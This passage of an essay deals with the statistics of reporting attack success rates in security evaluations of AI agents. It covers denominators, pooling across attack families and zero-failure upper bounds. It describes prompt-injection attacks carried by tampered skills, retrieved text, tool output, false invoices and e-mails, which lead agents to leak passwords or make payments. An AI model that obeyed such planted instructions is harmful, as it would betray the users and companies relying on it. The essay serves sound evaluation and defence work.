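The 72% interception rate is the share of attacks ResGate stopped that would otherwise have worked. It excludes attacks the agent would have resisted anyway, so it is the better figure for judging what the gate contributes. The 23.6% attack success rate describes the agent and the gate together, and is more useful to somebody deciding whether to deploy them. A more cautious agent with the same gate could have the same interception rate and a much lower attack success rate.

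However, the 23.6% appears to depend on the assumption that the attacks that failed without the defence, about 140 of them, were certain to fail again, and that the 210 that got past the gate were certain to succeed again. Zeng and colleagues ran the model at a setting that lets its behaviour vary from run to run, so a second attempt would probably have changed some of those results.

Random variation can distort the result more when testers rerun the agent and credit the defence with every attack that no longer works. Suppose 100 attacks each succeed half the time. About 50 succeed in the first run and enter the set. About 25 of those fail by chance in the second run, so a defence that does nothing appears to stop half of them. The interception rate avoids this error because it counts only the attacks that the gate blocks.

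A set of past successes has two other limits. It cannot reveal a defence that makes things worse, because every attack in it has already succeeded and the success rate can only stay at 100% or fall. It is also specific to the model used to choose it. Of the 150 attacks in the suite that misuse channels such as team chat and company e-mail, about 102 worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro (68.9% of the scorable runs) and about 144 worked on GPT-5.5 (96.0%). Even if every attack that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro also worked on GPT-5.5, a set chosen with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would leave out about 40 attacks that hijack GPT-5.5. A company that later switched to GPT-5.5 would be relying on an interception rate measured without those attacks.

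### When the attack or the defence changes the denominator

ResGate's behavior at least did not affect which attacks made up the 750. A more serious problem arises when the denominator depends on something that happens during the run under test.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that load skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and helper files. In each of its 155 cases, the user asks for something harmless, but an attacker has tampered with the skill or the files around it. After each run, a script checks whether the agent took the unsafe action. Jin and colleagues report the attack success rate over all cases and again over only those in which the agent fully completed the user's task.

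The safety ranking of two of the tested systems reverses when only completed tasks are counted. Both use Codex, a command-line coding agent, but with different models. Over all 155 cases, attacks succeeded in 42% with GPT-5.5 and 34% with MiniMax-M2.7, so MiniMax-M2.7 looks safer. Among completed tasks, attacks succeeded in 35% (23 of 66) with GPT-5.5 and 44% (12 of 27) with MiniMax-M2.7. The second gap may well be chance, since it is about 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 11 if the two samples are treated as independent.

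Jin and colleagues sensibly use the second rate to show that attacks also succeed when the agent does its job properly, and so are not just a by-product of botched work. But task completion should not be treated as a test of a trial's eligibility, because an agent can leak a password and also fail to finish the report it was asked for. Of the 52 attacks that succeeded with MiniMax-M2.7, 40 occurred in trials where the agent did not complete its task.

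Attacks and defences also affect how many tasks an agent completes. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 31.7% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.0% when Jin and colleagues ran the original tasks with clean skills. Adding written safety guidance cut successful attacks on the same system from 25 to 18 in 60, but completed tasks also fell, from 20 to 15. A set of protective rules for another agent, Claude Code, cut completed tasks from 20 to 17, while successful attacks went from 19 to 20. Comparing defences only on completed tasks therefore means comparing them on different sets of cases.

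In a hypothetical example of this problem, a company tests two defences for its payment agent by sending it 100 false invoices, 60 clumsy and 40 convincing. The first defence is a warning in the agent's instructions, and the agent finishes all 100 runs. The second makes the agent stop and wait for a person whenever an invoice looks odd. It stops on all 60 clumsy invoices and finishes the other 40 runs.

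| | Warning | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from 60 clumsy invoices | 5 | 0 |
| Payments from 40 convincing invoices | 10 | 8 |
| Failure rate over all 100 attacks | 15% | 8% |
| Runs in which the agent finished its task | 100 | 40 |
| Failure rate over finished runs | 15/100 = 15% | 8/40 = 20% |

Stopping to wait does better against clumsy invoices, against convincing ones and overall. It does worse in the last row because stopping removed its 60 safest runs from the denominator. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. Judging the e-mail filter only by the attacks that reached the agent is the same error.

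### Fixing eligibility in advance

Someone who wants to count only eligible trials can accept all of this, because none of it applies when the design fixes eligibility before the tested system runs. In the last example, the payment tool worked in all 100 trials, so all 100 were eligible under both defences and the right comparison is 15% against 8%. Stopping to wait was something the defence did, and it didn't change what was possible when the trial began.

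The rule is close to E9's conditions for dropping patients. Testers should decide which trials are eligible from the attack, the harness, the account and the definition of failure, and write the list down before the first run. Nothing the agent or its defence does afterwards can remove a trial from that list. Epidemiologists follow much the same rule when they ask whether a woman had a uterus before the cancer appeared.

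Under this rule, an undefended baseline has a smaller role. If an attack causes the failure in even one run on any model, the failure is clearly possible in that harness. A lack of successes is not enough to exclude an attack, because the model may have resisted it or the attack may have failed by chance. Showing that a whole family is ineligible takes separate evidence. Testers who want a narrower set of proven attacks can build one from several models and freeze it before testing the defence, as long as they describe the resulting rate as one for attacks already known to work.

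The rule also counts trials in which the agent was too inept to do harm. In the resource-hijacking study, Gemini-3.5-Flash had the lowest attack success rate of the four models, at 70.0%. But only 4.8% of its failed attacks ended in a refusal or another safety response, while in 83.3% the agent never used the resource. Zeng and colleagues warn that a low rate can therefore reflect weak execution rather than good protection. These trials should still count, even if they seem not to test the agent's caution, because the resource was there to misuse. Deciding afterwards which runs were too clumsy to count would again make the denominator depend on the agent's behaviour. Testers do better to include them and publish the reasons for failure alongside the rate, as that study does.

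Eligibility by design excludes trials that could not have failed, but it ignores how likely failure was in the remaining trials. It therefore doesn't protect against the trick of adding a payment tool to the extraction harness.

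## The case for reporting each attack family separately

Suppose the testers add a payment tool to the extraction harness, making all 120 extraction prompts eligible. Those prompts would dilute a single rate over the 240 eligible attacks. If the testers instead publish a count for each family, the figures for false invoices and e-mails stay the same.

People who hold the third view would report each attack family separately for every suite. They doubt that any single denominator is right, because a rate that mixes families depends on how many attacks of each kind the evaluator happened to write.

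A pooled rate is a weighted average. If family f has n_f trials and a failure rate of r_f, and the suite has N trials altogether, then

pooled rate = sum over families of (n_f / N) × r_f.

The family rates depend on how the agent responds to each kind of attack, but the weights n_f / N depend only on the suite. If two companies use different weights, their pooled rates can put two agents in the wrong order, as in this invented example:

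| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice attacks | 2/20 = 10% | 15/100 = 15% |
| E-mail attacks | 40/100 = 40% | 10/20 = 50% |
| All attacks | 42/120 = 35% | 25/120 = 21% |

Agent A does better against both kinds of attack, but its pooled rate is much worse because its testers wrote mostly e-mail attacks, which succeed more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Every trial in the table is eligible, so excluding trials that could not have failed does not fix the problem.

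### What a pooled rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain what has gone wrong in such a comparison. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability defined by a threat model. The threat model specifies a precise criterion for success, a distribution over the attacker's goals (how likely each harmful request is), and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources.

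They then give two conditions that together justify comparing two rates. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities. Measurement validity means that the observed rates measure those probabilities accurately. If one jailbreaking method succeeds in 65% of tests and another in 40%, the first succeeded more often in those tests, but calling it the better method requires both conditions.

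The comparison between Agents A and B fails the test of conceptual coherence because their pooled rates estimate failure over two different mixes of attacks. Running ten times as many trials in the same proportions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Two studies can also differ in how they combine repeated attempts. Some score one attempt per prompt, while others allow many and score the most promising response. If an attack works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10 = 65%. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts varied much more. An attacker who can keep trying can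 use prompts that have begun to work occasionally, and the flat average would not reveal them.

An evaluator can still pool attack families by stating a distribution of attacks and sampling from it, which gives the single rate a clear meaning. The payment company instead wrote 60 invoice attacks and 60 e-mail attacks, and nobody claimed that attackers use the two equally often. The family rates are easier to interpret, but they have some of the same problem because the 60 invoice attacks include both crude and convincing ones.

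### One rate for each kind of fake

People who test fingerprint and face recognition faced the same choice, and their international standard settles it in the definition of the error rate. These systems often include a detector that tries to reject fakes, such as printed photographs or silicone masks. The standard for testing these detectors is ISO/IEC 30107-3 (second edition, ISO 2023). In the standard, a fake is called a presentation attack instrument (PAI), and instruments made by the same method belong to one "species". Masks made in the same way would belong to one species even if they copied different faces.

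The main error rate for attacks is the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER. *Biometric Presentation Attack Detection* (2019) quotes the standard's definition, which covers only attacks "using the same PAI species" and gives the proportion that the detector mistakes for genuine. *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023) writes it as

APCER = 1 − (1/N) × (RES_1 + RES_2 + … + RES_N),

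where N is the number of attacks with that species, and RES_i is 1 if the detector recognises attack i as a fake and 0 if it does not. The Czech edition, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), has the same restriction to one species in its definition of a related rate, which measures how often an identification system lists the impersonated person among its matches.

Suppose a detector accepts 9 of 900 printed photographs and 40 of 100 silicone masks. Its APCER is 1% for photographs and 40% for masks. The pooled rate of 4.9% (49 of 1,000) is not an APCER under this definition.

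Some fakes also seem harder for real detectors to catch than others. Ngan, Grother and Hom's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (2023), a study for the American standards institute NIST, measured how well software detects various attack instruments in ordinary images. Biometric Update's *ID R&D claims leadership among ‘extremely accurate’ leaders in NIST PAD test* reports that one of the 82 algorithms had an APCER near zero for printed photographs and screen replays. The same outlet's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three algorithms kept wrongful rejections of genuine users below 5% in the silicone-mask test. These figures measure different errors, so they cannot show the size of the gap, but they suggest that masks were the harder test.

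Researchers do not always report error rates separately for each attack type. *Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) notes that the standard treats each attack type separately, but the paper's own formula for APCER divides all accepted attacks by all attacks. It adds that researchers typically average the APCER and the share of genuine users wrongly rejected into a single number. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers* (2020) also gives a single number, but uses the highest of the error rates calculated for each attack type.

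### Ledgers for agents

Some recent work on AI agents keeps its attack families separate too. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, test a system that gives each of an agent's claims a receipt, which links the claim to the passage it cites and to the run that produced it. In one set of tests, documents change, contain hostile instructions or contradict one another. Hu and colleagues print a ledger for these tests with the number of trials, the number of correct outcomes and a 95% interval for every family. Counting failures instead of correct outcomes gives these figures:

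| Family | Trials | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated document versions | 190 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Passages the agent may not use | 192 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | 320 | 24 | 7.5% |
| Instructions hidden in tool output | 320 | 35 | 10.9% |
| Conflicting sources | 352 | 39 | 11.1% |

Pooling the five families would give 101 failures in 1,374 trials, or 7.4%. If the testers had written ten times as many cases with outdated documents and the system had failed at the same rate, the pooled figure would have been 110 in 3,084, or 3.6%. The larger share of outdated-document cases would roughly halve the failure rate without any change in the system. Hu and colleagues combine the two kinds of hidden instruction into one resistance score of 90.8%, but they also print the separate counts so that readers can see a weakness in one family.

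Hu and colleagues' test of tampered receipts is a more extreme case. They altered each of 16 valid receipts in ten ways, making 160 trials. The system rejected all 144 receipts with nine kinds of tampering, such as changed quotations or reordered events. It accepted all 16 with the tenth kind, in which the source does not support the claim but shares enough words with it to satisfy a simple matching rule. They included this kind as a control and expected it to pass. The pooled failure rate of 10% is just the share of trials that used the tenth kind.

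*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that checks each tool call immediately before an agent executes it. The paper uses eight benchmarks and does not pool their results. Its main table gives the attack success rate in the worst group of attacks for each benchmark and model. With the defence in place on gpt-5.6-luna, these eight rates have a mean of 7.1%, but the highest is 30.8%, on the harder version of the InjecAgent benchmark. A reader who saw only the mean would not learn that nearly a third of those attacks still worked.

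Li and colleagues also summarise their results without adding up trials. They compare defences in 79 columns, each for one group of attacks on one model. PACE has the lowest attack success rate in 62 columns, ties for the lowest in 14 and does worse than another defence in three. This avoids giving large benchmarks extra weight, but a win by a tenth of a percentage point counts as much as a win by fifty points.

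A ledger for the original payment agent would show 0 failures in 60 invoice attacks and 0 in 60 e-mail attacks. The extraction and loop families would each show 120 trials, a dash in the failure column, and a note that no payment was possible. Readers could use these four lines to calculate the failure rate over all 360 attacks or over only the 120 eligible ones, but they couldn't recover the breakdown by family from "0 in 360".

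### Pooling by attempt or by case

Even within a family, evaluators have to decide whether to give equal weight to each attempt or to each case, where a case is one attack scenario that testers may attempt several times. *Cortex* (Dinu and Zeba, 2026) defines a success rate for each choice, for attacks on coding agents. If case i has n_i attempts and c_i successes, the attempt-pooled rate is the sum of all c_i divided by the sum of all n_i. The case-weighted rate is the average of c_i / n_i over the cases.

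The two agree when every case has the same number of attempts. Testers often try a promising attack more than the others, however, and then the rates can be far apart. Suppose they write four false e-mails for the payment agent:

| E-mail | Attempts | Payments | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 35 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The attempt-pooled rate is 36 successes in 100 attempts, or 36%. The case-weighted rate is (50% + 10% + 0% + 0%) / 4 = 15%. The 36% is the chance that an attempt picked at random from the log succeeded, so it depends on how the testers divided their attempts among the e-mails. The 15% is the chance of success for an attacker who picks one of the four e-mails at random and sends it once. Neither average shows that an attacker who knows which e-mail works best succeeds half the time.

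Dinu and Zeba use the attempt-pooled rate as their headline figure. For one of their intervals, they resample whole cases so that attempts at the same case stay together. They draw a new set of cases at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the rate, and do this 1,000 times. Like the margin of error in opinion polls, this method doesn't work when there are no failures, because every resample also has none and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

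Evaluators who combine families also have to choose how to weight them. In the receipts ledger, weighting the five family rates equally gives an average of 6.2%, while weighting every trial equally gives 7.4%. The 6.2% figure is right only for a system that encounters all five kinds of trial equally often, even though weighting families equally may look more neutral.

### Weighting families by expected use

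Software engineers have a better source of weights. To estimate how often a program will fail in use, they draw up an operational profile, which lists what people do with the program and how often. They then either run tests in those proportions or reweight the results afterwards. If w_f is the share of real attacks that belong to family f, and r_f is the failure rate for that family, the expected failure rate is the sum of w_f × r_f over the families.

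Suppose the payment agent fails in 2% of invoice attacks and 10% of e-mail attacks. A suite with equal numbers of each gives an overall failure rate of 6%. If the company's records show nine false invoices for every false e-mail, the expected rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. The company could use that rate to estimate its losses or set an insurance premium.

The profile can also include extraction and loop attacks, with a failure rate of zero, if the company actually receives them. If they make up two-thirds of its hostile messages, the failure rate per hostile message is 2.8% / 3, or about 0.9%. The company has to check that these attacks cannot cause a payment in the deployed system as well as in the test harness.

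The weights are hard to get. A new product has no attack history, and an old one has records only of the attacks that somebody noticed. Weights based on last year's attacks also assume that attackers will not change their methods when a method stops working.

### When the attacker chooses the family

An attacker who wants money and knows that false e-mails work five times as often as false invoices will send e-mails. The company's failure rate then rises from 2.8% to 10%, even though the agent hasn't changed. A weighted average of family rates can't exceed the highest rate, and it equals that rate when all the weight is on that family. The worst family's rate is therefore the expected failure rate against an attacker who knows the family rates and can use any family in the suite.

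One of the experiments with receipts shows how poorly an average can measure the risk from such an attacker. Hu and colleagues removed one check at a time from their system and measured how often it detected each of seven kinds of attack. Without the check that ties a claim to the run that produced it, detection of swapped claims fell from 99.2% to 3.1%, while the other six rates did not change. An attacker who knew what to swap would therefore succeed about 97% of the time, yet the plain average of the seven rates fell only from 99.6% to 85.8%.

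The worst family's failure rate can overstate the risk. A convincing silicone mask presumably takes more money and skill than a printed photograph, so a bank worried about opportunistic thieves might reasonably exclude masks. That decision belongs in the threat model, as a limit on the attacker's money and skill. The attacker may also not know which family works best, although anyone who can easily try several will soon find out.

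The worst rate in the suite can also understate the risk, because attackers can invent methods the testers did not think of. Li and colleagues ran a small search that adapted its attacks to the agent's responses. Against an undefended agent, it succeeded on 21 of 30 targets, and on nine of those the first success came from an attack the search had generated. With the PACE defense in place, it succeeded on none of the 30, though the 95% interval for the success rate extends to 11.4%.

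Chance also affects which family looks worst. Suppose an agent fails in exactly 5% of attacks from each of ten families, and testers run 20 independent trials per family. There is a 54% chance that at least one family will show three or more failures, an observed rate of at least 15%. An evaluator who reports the highest of many rates therefore needs simultaneous bounds, which account for the number of families.

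### Where one family ends and another begins

The most serious objection to family reporting is that evaluators can split or merge families to suit themselves. Merging two families can never raise the worst rate, because the merged rate lies between the two originals, and splitting a family can never lower it. A vendor therefore has a reason to merge families, while a researcher promoting a new attack has a reason to split them. If someone split a suite into single trials, one failure would make the worst rate 100%.

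Kearns (2026), *Why Trust Your Agent?*, shows how much the grouping of attacks can matter. The study tested agents that write medical reports, before and after a redesign that gave them fewer permissions. Attackers either planted text in the knowledge base that the agents search or typed it into fields of the patient's record. Kearns grouped the attacks by route and then by goal. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages and the total of 35 successes against the redesigned agents, assuming 100 trials for each route.

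| Grouping | Family | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| By route | Knowledge base | 31/100 = 31% | 10/100 = 10% |
| By route | Record fields | 42/100 = 42% | 25/100 = 25% |
| By goal | Change the Covid-19 diagnosis | 47/80 = 59% | 32/80 = 40% |
| By goal | Other goals, such as leaking data | 26/120 = 22% | 3/120 = 2.5% |
| None | All | 73/200 = 37% | 35/200 = 18% |

The worst rate against the redesign is 25% when the attacks are grouped by route and 40% when they are grouped by goal. Grouping by goal is more useful to a hospital because it shows that the redesign almost stopped the leaks but left false diagnoses common. Kearns is right to label this grouping exploratory and post hoc, because anyone who tries enough groupings will eventually find a striking one.

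The redesign also removed a third route, in which a user altered requests on the way to the server. In a pooled comparison, Kearns would have to either leave those attacks out, and so ignore that the redesign blocks them, or add trials that cannot succeed to the denominator. By reporting each family separately, Kearns can state that the route no longer exists.

In biometrics, a species is defined by how someone makes the fake, which testers know before they show it to the detector. Evaluators of agents could likewise limit manipulation by defining families by the route, the goal or both before they see any results. They could also publish the outcome of every trial, so that readers who distrust the grouping can try another. Hu and colleagues print their nine kinds of successful detection both as a list and as five broader groups. The choice of grouping is harmless here because every count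 is perfect, which readers can check from the printed counts. These steps don't produce a single correct set of families, so two honest evaluators may still draw the boundaries differently.

### Small families and single numbers

Splitting a suite also leaves fewer trials in each family. The payment agent had no failures in 120 eligible attacks, which gives an upper bound of 2.47% on its failure rate, but the 60 e-mail attacks alone give a bound of 4.87%. To a company, this higher bound looks like a penalty for reporting more information.

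The wider bound is the correct one for e-mails. Suppose the agent never falls for false invoices but pays in 4.87% of e-mail attacks. It would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 120 trials without a failure, the same chance that defines the pooled bound. The 2.47% bound describes the two families together, and evaluators can apply it to e-mails only if they assume the agent resists both kinds of attack equally well. The direct remedy is to run more e-mail attacks. Evaluators who cannot do that may use partial pooling, a statistical method that estimates each family's failure rate partly from the other families' results, but they have to justify the assumption that the families are similar.

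The last, practical objection is that separate rates can seem unhelpful to a manager who has to decide whether to release a product, or to a regulator who may have to write a limit into a rule. The evaluator can give them one number, as long as its meaning is clear. It can be the worst family's rate if the concern is a capable attacker who can choose among families, or a rate weighted by an operational profile if the goal is to forecast losses.

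Sometimes it is better to report no overall score. Dinu and Zeba define an overall index as the plain average of scores on five families of tasks, but they withhold it if any of the five is missing. They do not currently publish this index because their security results do not meet the conditions they set for inclusion. If they averaged the other four, the index would cover a different set of tasks under the same name.

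A release decision also does not require a single rate. The company could require an upper bound below 5% on the failure rate in every family that can cause a payment. The payment agent would narrowly pass, with upper bounds of 4.87% for both invoices and e-mails. Running more extraction prompts without a payment tool could not help it pass.

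## What each denominator does to the upper bound

The payment agent had no failures, which gives an upper bound on its failure rate of 0.83% over all 360 attacks and 2.47% over the 120 attacks that could have caused a payment. The two bounds are nearly equivalent, since each corresponds to about three expected failures. The 0.83% is lower because its denominator includes 240 attacks that could not have caused a payment.

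### Converting one bound into the other

As in the example with 12 payments, the rate over all attacks is w × p, where w is the eligible share of the suite and p is the failure rate among eligible attacks. The upper bounds follow this formula almost exactly. Here w is one third, and a third of the 2.47% bound for eligible attacks is 0.82%.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses the same identity to audit document filters. In a lawsuit, a filter may choose which documents the lawyers read, and somebody has to check how many relevant ones it omitted. The share of the collection that is both relevant and omitted equals the share omitted multiplied by the proportion of omitted documents that are relevant. Auditors can count the omitted documents without reading any, but they have to read a sample to estimate how many are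 relevant. Testers can likewise work out w from the design of the suite and need trials only to estimate p.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that reading only the documents the filter selected gives no useful limit on what it missed, since everything it left out might be relevant. Similarly, if a suite contained only extraction and loop attacks, the payment agent's eligible failure rate could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

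A low pooled bound can hide a high miss rate. In one of their examples, 1% of a collection is relevant, and an audit shows that the relevant documents a filter missed make up at most 0.5% of the collection. The filter may still have missed half of the relevant documents.

A reader can convert a pooled bound only if the evaluator publishes w or the number of eligible trials. "No failures in 360 attacks" is compatible with all of these:

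| Eligible attacks among the 360 | Bound over all attacks | Bound over eligible attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 120 | 0.83% | 2.47% |
| 36 | 0.83% | 7.98% |
| 12 | 0.83% | 22.1% |
| 1 | 0.83% | 95.0% |

If the company said only that at least a quarter of the attacks were eligible, a reader would still know that at least 90 were eligible and that the bound was at most 3.27%. Putting the number of eligible attacks into the formula is more accurate than dividing the pooled bound by w. Division works well for 120 eligible attacks, where it gives 2.49%, but for 12 it gives 24.9% instead of 22.1%.

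The same multiplication converts the bound for eligible trials into a bound for the attacks in actual use. If one in ten hostile messages could cause a payment, the bound per hostile message is a tenth of 2.47%, or 0.25%.

### Bounds on an average and on its parts

The zero-failure formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, but an agent probably resists some kinds of attack better than others. The formula survives this. If the agent fails in a share p₁ of invoice attacks and p₂ of e-mail attacks, the chance of a clean record is

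(1 − p₁)^60 × (1 − p₂)^60.

For a given average of p₁ and p₂, this product is largest when the two are equal. If both are 2.47%, the chance of a clean record is 5.0%. If the agent never falls for invoices but pays in 4.93% of e-mail attacks, the average is the same and the chance is 4.8%. Unequal rates make a clean record slightly *less* likely, so 2.47% is still a valid bound on the average and errs a little on the cautious side. (This is also why the formula gives 0.83% for the whole suite when a third of 2.47% is 0.82%. The 360 attacks are a very uneven mix, with 240 of them at zero.)

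For either family alone, 60 attacks support a bound of 4.87% rather than 2.47%. Someone who publishes a separate bound for each family has two chances to be wrong. The usual remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the claims. With 2.5% for each family, the bound rises to 1 − 0.025^(1/60), or 5.96%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies this correction to software that must meet several error limits before it may process documents unattended, and specifies that evaluators fix the division in advance. The shares can be unequal, so a company more worried about e-mails could give them 4% and invoices 1%, for bounds of 5.22% and 7.39%.

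The correction grows slowly with the number of families. A 1% upper bound on each of ten families at once requires 528 clean trials per family, compared with 299 for a single family.

Evaluators can avoid the correction altogether if they will make no claim after any failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests in which an agent attempts each step of a dangerous task separately and fails every time. They write the chance of an all-zero record as

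exp(−(n₁u₁ + n₂u₂ + …)), where uᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ),

and keep every combination of rates for which this chance is at least 5%. For the payment agent, that leaves the combinations where 60u₁ + 60u₂ is at most 2.996. In this set neither family's rate exceeds 4.87%, and the average of the two never exceeds 2.47%. All three limits hold together at 95% confidence, provided that the testers fixed the numbers of trials beforehand and would have claimed nothing if the agent had failed even once.

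The release rule requires a bound below 5% in every family. With 60 trials per family, one payment in either is enough to block release. An agent that pays in 5% or more of e-mail attacks has less than a 5% chance of a clean e-mail record, so the company would release it less than 5% of the time, however it does on invoices. The release decision can therefore use the uncorrected bound of 4.87%, and the agent passes. The company would need the corrected bound of 5.96% if it meant to publish an e-mail bound even after a failure on invoices and wanted its published bounds to all be true at once, with 95% confidence.

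### Letting families inform one another

In partial pooling, evaluators assume that the families' failure rates vary around a common average and move each family's estimate towards that average. The estimates for families with few trials move furthest. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses a model of this kind to check its main results, with test items in place of families. The model gives each item its own baseline but assumes that all the baselines come from one distribution.

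Suppose a weaker payment agent makes 3 unauthorised payments in 60 invoice attacks and 9 in 60 e-mail attacks, an average of 10%. In a simple version of partial pooling, the evaluators add 60 extra trials to each family at that average rate, which means 6 extra failures. If they carelessly include the extraction and loop families in the average, it falls to 12 in 360, or 3.3%, and the 60 extra trials contain only 2 failures.

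| Family | Observed | Pooled with eligible families only | Pooled with all four families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice attacks | 5% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| E-mail attacks | 15% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| Extraction | no payment possible | left out | 1.1% |
| Loops | no payment possible | left out | 1.1% |

Every rate in the last column is wrong. Two families that cannot cause a payment have a positive rate, and the e-mail rate is more than a third lower because of trials that had nothing to do with e-mail. In a fuller analysis, the evaluators would estimate the weight from the data. Two families at exactly zero would make the families look less alike, which would lower the weight and remove some of the error, but the estimates would still move towards zero.

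Partial pooling is least helpful when nothing has failed. If invoice and e-mail attacks are equally hard for the agent to resist, the bound on each is 2.47%, and if their difficulties are unrelated, it is 4.87%. A partial-pooling model will usually give a bound between these, but a record with no failures contains almost no information about how much the two families differ, so the bound depends mainly on what the evaluators assumed about that difference.

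### How many trials to plan

Evaluators can turn the zero-failure formula round to find how many clean trials a given bound requires:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − bound).

Only eligible trials count towards n, so the size of the whole suite is n divided by w.

| Bound wanted | Eligible attacks needed | Attacks needed if a third are eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 177 |
| 1% | 299 | 897 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8,985 |

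A company that reads "299 trials for a 1% bound" and runs 299 attacks in the payment suite's proportions gets about 100 eligible ones. If all of those are clean, the upper bound is 2.95%, roughly three times the target. Running 299 invoice and e-mail attacks is cheaper than enlarging the whole suite until 299 attacks are eligible. The company can then choose the number of extraction and loop attacks separately, based on what it wants to know about leaks and loops.

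A test of the minimum size is also hard to pass. An agent that pays in only 0.1% of eligible attacks, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes an auditing protocol for AI research agents that needs 90 clean runs to show, with 99% confidence, that the event it looks for occurs in at most 5% of runs. The protocol registers 96 runs in advance. If the true rate were 1%, there would be only a 38% chance that all 96 were clean.

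Evaluators who expect an occasional failure can plan for one, but they have to do so before the test starts. One failure in 473 eligible trials still gives an upper bound just under 1%. If they instead run 299 trials and extend the test to 473 only after seeing one failure, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass at one stage or the other 7.6% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that testers who use the results to decide when to stop need a sequential method, which allows for repeated looks at the data.

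Kaur asks how much a clean record should shift the odds between two hypotheses, such as failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. Each clean trial multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, so 138 clean trials halve those odds and 458 reduce them tenfold. The payment agent's 120 eligible attacks reduce them by a factor of 1.8. Putting all 360 attacks into the same formula would raise the claimed factor to about 6.

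Kaur then replaces the two failure rates with the chance that the test procedure produces a failure under each hypothesis. If these chances are equal, as they are for the extraction prompts, a clean trial doesn't favor either hypothesis.

Her calculation shows a limit on what testing can achieve for rare failures. If testing is limited to 100,000 independent trials, and the question is whether the failure rate is p or half of p, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds of the higher rate once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. If only a third of the trials are eligible, that threshold rises to about 4.2 in 100,000. Testing is more informative when failures are more common. When the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as a run with one failure. Both results favour the lower rate because a system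 that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts.

### Repeated scenarios

All these figures assume independent trials. Testers often run the same scenario several times because a model's answers vary. Suppose the 120 eligible runs are 12 scenarios, each run ten times. If the agent always treats a given scenario the same way, nine of every ten runs repeat a known result. The effective number of trials is then 12, and the upper bound is 22.1%.

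Most agents fall somewhere between this and full independence. Statisticians measure where with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 when runs of the same scenario always agree. With m runs per scenario, a common approximation of the effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

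The loss can be large in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, has 20 runs per prompt and a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 runs are worth about 407 independent runs. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same item ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By this measure, repeated ratings of one item are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ratings, however many there are.

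Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size straight into the zero-failure formula, which is meant for a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a model such as the beta-binomial, in which each scenario has its own failure rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. For 12 scenarios with ten clean runs each, the two methods give these bounds:

| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from effective size | Beta-binomial bound |
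|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 2.47% | 2.47% |
| 0.1 | 63 | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 12 | 22.1% | 22.1% |

The methods agree at the two ends, but the shortcut is noticeably too pessimistic in the middle.

ρ can't be estimated from a clean record, because every run has the same result. *Who Gets Named* had this problem with a group of 600 runs with no events. Both models that could have accounted for clustering broke down, so the study reports the exact bound and the rule of three for 600 trials, about 0.5%. At 20 runs per prompt, 600 runs would be about 30 prompts, and 30 independent trials give an upper bound of 9.5%. Evaluators with a clean record have to take a value of ρ from a similar system that sometimes fails, or report the cautious bound as well.

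Whether the company needs the cautious bound of 22.1% depends on which failure rate it wants to estimate. That bound applies to new scenarios like the 12 in the test. The company may care only about those 12, perhaps because it repeats them as a fixed check before every release. If so, and if it resets the agent between runs, each run is a separate draw from the model's randomness. The earlier argument about averages then applies, and the upper bound on the mean failure rate over those 12 scenarios is 2.47%.

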